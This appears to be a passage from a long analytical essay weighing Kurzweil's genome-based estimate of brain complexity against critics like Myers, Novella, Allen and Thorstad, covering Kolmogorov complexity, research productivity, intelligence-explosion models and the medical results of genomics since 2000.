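Kurzweil replied that Myers had misunderstood the purpose of the calculation. Myers (2010) quotes the reply at length in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. Kurzweil said he had predicted that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He had brought up the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. The calculation was "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He expected researchers to learn how the brain works by studying brains.

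This answers much of Myers's first post, in which he assumed Kurzweil wanted to compute a brain from its DNA. Kurzweil also repeated that the brain contains many copies of the same modules, with about a billion in the cortex, the folded outer layer that people use for abstract thought. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he put the number at 300 million, each with roughly 100 neurons and all running the same algorithm. He acknowledged that this goes against much of neuroscience, where researchers think different regions use different algorithms.

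Myers was not persuaded. He argued that a small amount of initial information can't limit the complexity of a process if later interactions keep adding more. For example, counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show how much information went into Microsoft Word. Someone who built a perfect imitation of the processor would still need to buy software for it, such as the video game Halo: Reach.

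But programmers added the information in Halo from outside, and the closest equivalent for a brain is experience. According to Ganapati, Kurzweil had already conceded that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until somebody trained it and filled it with knowledge. Myers's remark about neurons is harder to answer. Pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, share a general form, but each has its own branches and connections. Myers says that these differences matter and that the genome doesn't specify them.

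### Novella's verdict

In Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella sides mostly with Myers over Kurzweil but finds Myers too harsh, and he expects researchers to build an artificial brain eventually. His main objection is to Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella replies that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception requires using both eyes, and language areas need exposure to language.

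He also denies that the modules simply repeat, because each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body. The primary visual cortex resembles a grid, which is partly why researchers have made the most progress there. Novella calls such regions the lowest-hanging fruit and warns against treating them as typical. Al Fin had made a similar complaint about the cerebellum, which has little to do with conscious thought.

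Novella is right that nobody can cleanly separate the brain's design from its experience. But much of the experience a brain needs is ordinary. Children who grow up in different cities see different streets, but their visual cortices develop in much the same way. Engineers could give a machine similar input with a camera. The need for experience makes an artificial brain harder to finish, but it does not show that the starting design must be long.

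### What the length of a description measures

Kurzweil and Myers were partly arguing about different quantities. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. So do the first million digits of pi, although they look random. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results can produce it.

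The shortest program depends on the programming language, and the genome's language is a living cell. To grow a newborn's brain inside a computer, a programmer would have to supply more than DNA. Measured in bits, and ignoring a small constant,

K(newborn brain) ≤ G + C + E + N

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity and G is the length of the compressed genome. C describes the fertilised egg and how molecules and cells behave. E is whatever reaches the embryo from outside, and N describes chance events during growth.

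Kurzweil's estimate covers only G. For a healthy but otherwise unspecified brain, E and N could be small, since the program could simulate typical surroundings and choose the chance events at random. For a copy of a particular adult's brain, E and N would have to include a lifetime of experience and chance events, so the estimate is almost no help with whole-brain emulation.

The difficulty is C. Kurzweil told the Times that the figure of 50 million bytes held true "even including the genetic machinery". He is partly right, because the genome encodes most of the molecules that read it. But a computer has no working egg or chemistry built in. A programmer could keep C short by including only the basic laws of physics, but would then need an impossibly large computer to follow every molecule in an embryo. The programmer could instead include shortcuts, such as what RHEB does to other proteins,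 but biologists would have to discover each one first, and each would make C longer.

The genome's size is good evidence of how much information must be added to a cell to get a human brain, but much weaker evidence of how much must be added to a computer.

### Short to write, long to run

In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. A million zeros are shallow, and so are a million coin tosses, because a program can just print the list. A detailed picture of the Mandelbrot set is deeper, because the computer must repeat a short formula many times. A brain is probably very deep, because billions of cells work for months to build it.

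Simulating even a fully developed brain takes far more memory than describing its design. Ganapati cites an estimate by Dharmendra Modha of IBM that a simulation would need 3.2 petabytes of memory and 36.8 quadrillion calculations per second. That is 128 million times as much memory as Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Supercomputers passed the required speed years ago, but an accurate simulation also requires knowing how the brain is connected.

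### Short to write, hard to find

A short description can also be very hard to discover. The compression contest included a file of numbers that looked random. One team worked out that a simple arithmetic formula had generated them, and used the formula to make the file extremely small. The team's program couldn't do the same for a similar file with a different starting number. Ribeiro and colleagues explain that such data are almost incompressible to anyone who doesn't know how they were made.

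The number of possible files of 25 million bytes is 2 to the power of 200 million, which has about 60 million digits. Kurzweil expected better brain scans, including maps of the brain's connections, to guide the work, so nobody would have to search those files blindly. But the size of the genome doesn't indicate how long that work will take. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no measure of how much researchers already knew, how much they still needed to know or how fast they were learning it. Novella added that the problem may get harder as researchers go deeper.

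Even finding a description of the brain wouldn't guarantee that we understood it. Parents have always created brains without knowing how they work or how to improve them, and Al Fin pointed out that knowing how to create one would not immediately explain either.

### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists have since studied how a small genome can produce a large working network. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch in size a "genomic bottleneck", an idea that co-author Anthony Zador had developed earlier.

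The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection needs only about 90,000 entries, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human genome can hold only about ten times as much, but a list of the connections in the human cortex might take at least a million billion bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold. The human genome must therefore encode rules for making connections instead of a list. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" can specify a grid of any size.

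A rule like that produces a tidy pattern, but animals are born with useful skills. A spider, for example, can build a web soon after birth. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compact rules could also produce a network that does something useful before any training. They used a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has about 600,000 adjustable connections. A much smaller "genomic" network received the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly to connect them.

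The researchers repeatedly trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one's output. Eventually, a genomic network with about 2,000 numbers could generate a large network that recognised 94 percent of new digits without further training. Guessing would get 10 percent, and ordinary training reached about 98 percent. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79 percent. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the pattern of connections mattered and not just the range of their strengths.

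On a harder task, sorting colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, networks compressed 92-fold scored 76 percent without further training, compared with 89 percent for a fully trained network. The compressed networks started ahead but did not learn faster. Inherited connections suited to digits did not help recognise clothes, although some early layers from the photograph task did help with house numbers.

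These experiments support Kurzweil's claim that a short description can generate a much larger, working system. They don't show that it can do so on the scale of a brain, which would need compression at least a hundred times stronger than the best they achieved. The researchers also say that their method isn't a realistic model of how brains develop. They found the short description only by repeatedly training the large network on its task, so they already had a way to get the solution they were compressing. A 2023 paper, *Complex computation from developmental priors*, still calls it a "mystery" how development turns a genome into circuits for particular tasks.

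### A blueprint, a program or something else?

Kurzweil treats the genome as a design, while Myers says it is data. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) describe it in a way that partly supports both views. They reject the popular comparison to a blueprint because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the finished object, and genes don't correspond to body parts that way. They also consider the word "program" misleading because it suggests explicit instructions that a machine carries out in order.

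They compare the genome to part of an autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to compress data through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses reduces each picture to a few numbers, called latent variables, that capture what horses have in common. Its other half, the decoder, can turn such numbers into new pictures of horses. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, DNA holds the latent variables, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. No stretch of DNA stands for a particular thought, just as no single latent variable stands for a horse's leg.

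On this account, Kurzweil is right that the genome is a highly compressed description. Mitchell and Cheney add that it can't hold enough information to specify the position and type of every cell. But latent variables are useless without the right decoder, which in an artificial system is often far larger than the numbers it decodes. Decoding is harder in biology because an embryo has to keep building new decoders as it grows. Even the fertilised egg contains more than its DNA sequence, since proteins package the DNA and make some parts easier to reach than others. This is the C in the inequality above, and Kurzweil leaves almost all of it out of his arithmetic.

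### The comparison with a language model

Language models show that a short program can produce something enormous. The core code for training one can be a few hundred lines long. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, ended up with 175 billion learned numbers, which take up 350 billion bytes at two bytes each. Judged only by the length of its training code, GPT-3 would seem even simpler than the brain does in Kurzweil's argument.

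This partly helps Kurzweil's case, because it shows that a system can be fluent and knowledgeable even though nobody wrote its knowledge into its design. The complexity of an adult brain therefore doesn't prove that its design is equally complex. This also fits his remark that a simulated brain would need training.

But the comparison also helps Myers and Novella. Most of the information in GPT-3 came from text that people had written, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Measuring the code would reveal almost nothing about what the model had learned, and engineers who know every line of it still can't explain most of what the learned numbers do. If the brain is similar, finding its short design would leave much of how it works unexplained. The few hundred lines of code also rely on far larger software libraries and on chips that took decades to develop. A genome relies on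 a cell in the same way, but people can look up how the libraries and chips work because people built them.

The comparison between the genome and training code fails at birth, because a language model starts with random numbers and learns almost everything from its data, while a newborn animal already has a partly organised brain and some useful behaviour. A child also hears perhaps tens of millions of words in ten years, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 was trained on. Children may make up some of the difference through what they see, touch and try out. The rest would have to come from the genome, which may therefore contain much that a few hundred lines of training code do not.

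## Can technological trends be extended across problems that grow harder?

Kurzweil bases his dates for understanding the brain on a law of progress that he drew mainly from the history of computers, not on the size of the genome, which gives no date. His critics answer that he applies this law to problems that get harder as researchers solve the easy parts. Both claims can be true, so the forecast depends on whether the means of solving the problems improve faster than the problems get harder.

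### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and describes two feedback loops. People use the better methods from one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the exponential rate itself rises. He accepts that any method eventually exhausts its potential, but argues that researchers then switch to a new one, which he calls a paradigm shift, and growth continues.

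If the overall rate of progress doubled steadily every decade, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil estimates about 20,000 years because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Five methods of computing followed one another, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, describes only the last of them. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and a sixth method to take over.

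No sixth computing method arrived on time, and the computer Kurzweil had forecast for 2019 was almost eleven doublings faster than the one people could buy. Computing kept getting cheaper, partly because engineers adapted graphics chips to other work, but more slowly than the yearly doubling he had described.

### Seven doublings of the genome

Kurzweil's favourite example from outside computing is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, which began in 1990 and was meant to take fifteen years. He told Fortune that after seven years only 1 percent was done and critics called the goal impossible. But 1 percent, doubled every year, exceeds 100 percent after seven more years.

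He has also said that the project was 2 percent done after ten years, which doesn't fit a yearly doubling from 1 percent in year seven. A straight-line projection would have been far too long in either version. At 1 percent every seven years, the project would have taken 700 years, but it ended in 2003.

In his 2010 Skepticblog post, Novella accepted the genome example but thought Kurzweil had picked a favourable one. The last tenth of the genome, he wrote, was no harder to read than the first, so faster machines produced faster progress to the end. On other problems, each 1 percent of improvement may be much harder than the one before, and he used a factor of ten to illustrate this.

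Even in the genome, some parts were harder to sequence than others. When the project ended, about 8 percent of the sequence was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. A reader mentioned some of these gaps in a comment on Novella's post. If the yearly doubling had continued, the rest would have taken about six weeks, but it took until 2022 and required new machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA at a time. Part of the delay was probably due to a lack of interest, because the missing stretches contained few known genes.

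Reading DNA is also much easier than explaining what it does. Kurzweil later wrote that finishing the genome sequence was only the beginning of a "more daunting" process of understanding it. The seven doublings are a good argument against judging a project by its slow start, but they measure data collection, and Horgan's complaints were about understanding and cures.

### What happens when each step costs more

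A simple model shows what Novella's factor of ten would mean. Suppose that research effort doubles every year, counting better instruments and computers as well as people. Suppose also that a problem consists of steps, each of which takes ten times as much effort as the last. After *t* years the total effort so far is proportional to 2^t, and the total cost of *n* steps is roughly proportional to 10^n. Setting the two equal gives

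n = t / log₂(10) ≈ t / 3.3

Each step therefore takes about 3.3 years, however long the doubling continues. Doubling for ten years multiplies the yearly effort by about a thousand but completes only three steps. If each step is 1 percent of the problem, solving the whole problem takes more than three centuries.

The result changes a great deal when difficulty rises more slowly. In the table, effort still doubles every year, and the right-hand column gives the long-run pattern.

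| Cost of successive steps | Steps completed |
|---|---|
| Always the same | Total doubles every year |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | Total doubles every two years |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | Total doubles every three years |
| Each 1.1 times the last | About seven a year |
| Each twice the last | One a year |
| Each ten times the last | One every 3.3 years |

Novella's account of the genome fits the top row of the table. In the next two rows, the problem keeps getting harder, but progress is still exponential, with a longer doubling time. When each step takes a fixed percentage more work than the last, as in the lower half of the table, progress is linear. If that percentage keeps rising, progress slows down.

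So a problem can get harder forever without stopping exponential progress. Novella would need to show that the difficulty of understanding the brain multiplies with each step, and Kurzweil that it doesn't, but neither had measured it. The model also leaves out any effect that completing a step has on the effort, although Kurzweil's law depends on each advance making the next easier to reach.

### The complexity brake

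In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) gave this objection its best-known name, the "complexity brake". They argued that a Singularity by 2045 would need smarter software as well as faster hardware, and that writing this software would first require a scientific understanding of human thought. They considered other routes and thought them no quicker. They also argued that laws like Kurzweil's "will work until they don't", because they only extend past rates of progress into the future.

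The complexity brake is their claim that a natural system gets harder to understand the more closely researchers study it. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they write that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. This goes further than Novella's point that later steps take more effort, because researchers also keep discovering that there are more steps than they thought. A project can then advance every year without its estimated completion getting any closer.

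They added that brain science advances irregularly. According to AI Impacts, their examples included the discovery that adult brains can reorganise themselves. Nobody could have predicted the date of that discovery by extending a graph.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that the two men cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book whose title they were mocking. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes his main arguments. He compares his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. Similarly, he argues, the overall price and capacity of computers follow a smooth path even though single inventions are unpredictable.

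Kurzweil's comparison of his law to the behaviour of a gas makes the law seem better supported than it is. A litre of air contains more than ten thousand billion billion molecules, and physicists can derive its behaviour from their motion. Kurzweil has only one history of computing, covering five methods, and he has no such derivation for his law.

His answer to "until they don't" is better. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and the pressure to find a replacement grew as that limit approached. He thinks Allen confused the end of one method with the end of progress in computing. Speech recognition later became a good example of his point. Novella had cited it in 2010 as a technology with diminishing returns, but within a few years neural networks made it accurate enough for ordinary phones.

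Pressure to find a new method doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone will pay for it. The blogger who reproduced the exchange accused Kurzweil of reasoning that because people have solved hard problems before, they will solve all the remaining ones. Passenger aircraft are a counterexample, because they got faster for half a century and then stopped improving in speed. Airliners today fly at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, because supersonic flight proved too expensive and too loud.

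Kurzweil repeated his argument from the genome when he discussed the brain. He also said he wanted to learn the principles by which groups of neurons process information rather than blindly copy every neuron. That makes some of the variation Allen and Greaves described less important. It does not refute their central claim, because the smooth curves in his reply measure the price and capacity of tools, and he gave no comparable curve for how much neuroscientists understood.

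### Cheaper sequencing, dearer drugs

Medicine has good measurements of both a tool and a result. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $525 in 2022. The cost halved every fourteen months on average, much faster than Moore's law. It fell unevenly. New kinds of machine cut the cost almost a thousandfold between late 2007 and early 2012, but it fell only about fifteenfold over the following decade.

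Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, found the opposite trend in new medicines. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950, according to Horgan's summary in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Scannell and his colleagues called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell noted that the yield per dollar fell about a hundredfold over the same decades in which the tools of drug research improved as fast as computer chips or faster.

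This is the best evidence for Horgan's position in 2010, because it shows that tools can improve exponentially for sixty years while results get worse. It is weaker evidence that biology's complexity was the cause, because Scannell and his colleagues also blamed stricter regulators and competition from old drugs. A new ulcer medicine, for example, has to improve on good ones that are now cheap, so the task gets harder even if the biology doesn't. Scannell and three co-authors reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010.

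### The workforce behind Moore's law

Economists have looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide economic or technical growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports this pattern for Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in productivity at about 6.8 percent a year.

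Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost every area they studied, including farming and medicine. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up study had similar results outside the United States. Clancy reviews related research and reaches the conclusion stated in his title, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

The chip figures fit poorly with Kurzweil's law. He presents Moore's law as progress that speeds up further progress, but it continued only because companies kept hiring. Kurzweil could reply that growing investment is one of his two feedback loops, but no industry can keep multiplying its workforce by 18 every forty years.

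A critic writing in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reads the same figures differently. The critic counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense, and a 25-fold increase in researchers. The critic asks why anyone would expect the step from 32 million to 64 million to take no more people than the step from one to two. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity *rose* more than a millionfold.

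So it matters what counts as a step. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling of chip density as one step, however large the increase, while in Eroom's law each new drug is one step. By these measures, research productivity in chips and in drugs fell at similar rates, halving every nine or ten years, but the rates describe different kinds of output.

The chip data also show that difficulty can grow far more slowly than Novella's factor of ten. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling needed roughly 14 percent more researchers than the last. If research effort had doubled every year, as in the model above, density would have doubled about every ten weeks. Effort actually grew by about 7 percent a year, which was just enough to keep Moore's law on schedule.

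### Thorstad's case against the Singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses these findings in a general argument against the version of the forecast that descends from I. J. Good, in which machines improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that machines may reach human intelligence and that it makes sense to measure intelligence, and doubts only that it could grow so fast for so long.

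He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs unusually strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and even a better fisherman has fewer left to catch. Machines may be excellent researchers, but they will have to solve the same problems.

Bottlenecks could slow self-improvement too. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as mining materials and building chip plants. The smallest transistors are also only about ten atoms wide, so they can't shrink much further.

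Finally, Thorstad objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in performance.

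Thorstad then argues that leading defenders of the Singularity haven't met these objections. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a more intelligent system will be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer when most people could not. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that computers had been doubling in ability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points to the 18-fold increase in effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

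These criticisms are sound, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Thorstad's claim about steady gains depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving its odds exponentially. It is hard to say whether "steady" or "exponential" is the right description.

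Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth. At least one candidate now exists, the "time horizon" estimated by the research organisation METR. This is the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ord describes its growth as exponential or possibly faster, but he doesn't regard it as a measure of general intelligence. A system that never made a mistake on such tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

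The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* replies more directly to the recent philosophical criticism. It agrees that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety. This concedes most of Thorstad's argument but rejects the reassurance a reader might take from it. Thorstad continued to defend his position in an October 2025 interview with Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

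### When the researchers are machines

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that gets emptier with every catch, but progress might also increase the number of researchers. Chip companies had to find and train the extra researchers they needed. If AI systems did the research, every improvement in their efficiency would let the same computers run more of them.

Ord analyses this case with a model that economists use for ordinary research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that the amount of computing hardware is fixed. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers. This multiplies their output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. Doubling *A* also makes the next percentage gain harder to find, by a factor of 2^β. The result is

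percentage growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, even though each improvement is harder than the last, and slows if β is larger. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad's evidence that productivity is falling can't settle the matter until someone compares λ and β.

Each doubling of chip density required about 14 percent more researchers. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, the industry would have had far more than it needed. The main limit on progress would then have been other bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build a chip plant, which extra researchers can't eliminate.

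Software doesn't require such plants, but the evidence about it is less clear. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues the most detailed on the subject. They found that the returns to software research may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth, but the evidence wasn't conclusive. The research they studied was also done by people, and AI researchers might duplicate one another's work either more or less than people do.

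Improvements can also continue forever and still add up to very little. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) describes a case where each gain is half the size of the one before, as in Yudkowsky's process that fizzles out. Yampolskiy (2017) defends the forecast against Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, but he has also written that diminishing returns set in quickly once researchers have found the easy improvements.

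Ord adds a limit that most models leave out, the time needed for each loop from one AI system to a better successor. In an example the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, computers do all the research needed to double their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the loop keeps getting shorter without limit. He thinks this very unlikely, since training a new model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Once the loop stops getting shorter, growth might settle into a very fast exponential.

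Kurzweil never forecast an infinite rate of progress, and Ord notes that Kurzweil thought infinite knowledge hard to explain in a finite world. Much slower progress would still be enough to leave unaided humans behind. If AI sped up its own field tenfold, Ord writes, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. Thorstad's arguments are strong against the claim that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent than people within months, but much weaker against the claim that progress will speed up tenfold for a few years.

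### Why the curve doesn't show where it will end

Exponential growth in the real world usually turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The simplest kind is the logistic curve. If *K* is the ceiling, then

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − A/K)

When *A* is 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 percent of its starting value. At 10 percent of the ceiling, it is still 90 percent, a difference that would be easy to miss in rough data. But a technology that doubles yearly at first needs only about three more years to go from 10 percent to 50 percent of the ceiling, where its growth rate is half its starting value.

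Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1 million. After five years they stand at 31 and 32, and hardly anybody could tell them apart. After ten years they stand at about 506 and 1,023, which is about half of the first ceiling and a thousandth of the second.

World population is Thorstad's example of a trend extended too far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population growth and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day passed recently with about 8.3 billion people alive. Their curve fitted the past well, but the growth rate peaked within a decade of their paper and has fallen since. The earlier figures showed no sign of this fall because its causes, such as contraception and schooling for girls, were only beginning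 to have an effect.

Kurzweil treats each method of computing as an S-curve, with a new curve starting as the old one flattens. A series of S-curves can add up to a long exponential. But the curve for the old method doesn't show whether a new method is coming, so each extension of the series assumes that one will arrive.

People can sometimes predict a trend's ceiling from facts beyond its past data. Everyone knew that the Human Genome Project couldn't read more than 100 percent of the genome. Kurzweil foresaw trouble for Moore's law because he knew the size of an atom, which he couldn't have learned from a graph of past chips. For machine intelligence, Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. He expects growth to level off at one of them, but nobody knows how far above human ability any of them lies.

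He also warns that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Rising returns are some evidence for an explosion, but they could fall later, and low returns could recover. Because much depends on how quickly one AI system can lead to the next, he suggests that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report how long that takes.

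## What has genetics delivered to medicine since 2000?

Cheaper DNA sequencing helps patients only if doctors can act on the results. In 2000 the leaders of the Human Genome Project said doctors would soon be able to, and some gave dates. Ten years later Horgan cited the disappointing medical progress as evidence against the Singularity. Data on tests, drugs and death rates from the sixteen years since then show how much of the shortfall he cited was temporary.

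### The promises of June 2000

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced that scientists had completed a first survey of the human genome. In the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), he predicted a revolution in the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. He said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation. Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, said there was at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". He said about 2,000 Americans were dying of cancer each day. The actual number was closer to 1,500, and it has since risen to about 1,700, in a larger and older population.

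Francis Collins, who led the public project, was more specific. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, he, McKusick and Jegalian expected predictive tests for many common conditions by 2010 and gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. Twenty years later, the trade magazine GEN reviewed several other forecasts Collins had made in talks and judged them fairly accurate overall. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions* reports that he also forecast an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030, which GEN did not discuss.

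| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | On sale by then |
| Success for gene therapy in a few conditions | 2010 | First US approval for an inherited disease in 2017 |
| Designer drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | The main new diabetes drugs came from hormone research |
| A treatment matched to the mutations in every tumour | 2020 | Routine in some cancers, but most patients have no matching drug |
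| Genetic tests before doctors prescribe many drugs | 2020 | Still relatively rare |
| A genome for less than $1,000 | 2030 | A manufacturer claimed it in 2014 |
| Average lifespan of 90 | 2030 | US life expectancy was 79.0 in 2024 |

Collins was too cautious about the cost of reading DNA and too hopeful about most of the treatments, although this was his own field. A genome project newsletter, archived at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published an even more hopeful forecast that the number of drugs would grow at least sixfold by 2020, from about 500 in 2000. That required about 2,500 new drugs, but US regulators approved between 600 and 700.

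### The verdict of 2010

Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, reported that geneticists looking for the causes of common illnesses were "almost back to square one". He cited a study in which Nina Paynter and her colleagues in Boston checked 101 genetic variants, which earlier studies had linked to heart disease, against the health of 19,000 women over 12 years. The variants had no value for predicting who would fall ill, and asking about family history worked better.

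Andrew Pollack's companion article, which a cystic fibrosis charity reprinted as *Researchers Still Expect Genetic Mapping Project Will Lead to New Drugs*, covered the drug industry. The big companies had roughly doubled their research spending in a decade, to $46 billion, but the number of new drugs each year had stayed about the same. Genomics had given them thousands of proteins that a drug might act on, but little knowledge of what each one did. Pollack's best example was cystic fibrosis. Scientists had found the gene in 1989, and 21 years later no drug based on that discovery was on sale.

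Horgan quoted both articles accurately but selectively. Pollack also blamed stricter testing requirements for the shortage of new drugs and named a few products that genomics had helped create, including an osteoporosis drug approved two weeks earlier.

Horgan's third example was a series of failures of targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecules instead of poisoning all dividing cells. Fierce Pharma's *Roche, Pfizer cancer meds fail trials* describes two of these failures. Avastin did not help men with prostate cancer live longer, and Sutent failed against breast cancer in two studies. Both drugs interfere with a tumour's blood supply, and neither company had selected patients because they had a mutation that its drug was meant to attack.

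Drugs for patients with a particular mutation were already doing better. Medical Xpress (2010) reported in June that more than 90 percent of patients had responded in early tests of crizotinib, a drug for the 4 percent of lung cancer patients whose tumours carry a certain genetic fault. That figure was too high. In the results the researchers published that autumn, tumours had shrunk in 57 percent of patients and stopped growing in most of the others. This was still remarkable for advanced lung cancer, and crizotinib went on sale in 2011, only four years after scientists had found the fault in lung tumours.

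In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) called the consequences for clinical medicine "modest" and wrote that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. He also reviewed six of his predictions for 2010 and found, with some caveats, that all had come true. Most were about policy, such as a US ban on genetic discrimination, or the availability of tests. His list omitted the forecast about gene therapy, which had failed. He told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay in "the next 10 to 20 years", a period that ends in 2030.

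### Why common diseases resisted

A single damaged gene causes cystic fibrosis, but hardly any common disease has a single genetic cause. To find the genes that contribute to a common disease, researchers run a genome-wide association study. They take DNA from thousands of people with the disease and thousands without it, read it at about a million places where people often differ, and check whether any variant is more frequent among the patients.

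If researchers accepted the usual 1 in 20 risk of a false alarm in each of a million comparisons, they would get about 50,000 false alarms. They therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only differences that chance would produce less than 5 times in 100 million. This rule excludes nearly all the false alarms, but it also excludes real effects too small to detect in the sample.

Most of the real effects were small. The first genome-wide studies of type 2 diabetes appeared in 2007 and found 10 relevant places in the genome. According to *Genetics of Type 2 Diabetes*, each common variant raised the risk by less than 40 percent, and most by less than 15 percent. If 10 in every 100 people develop the disease, a 15 percent increase means that 11.5 in every 100 carriers do, a difference too small to be much use to a doctor advising one patient.

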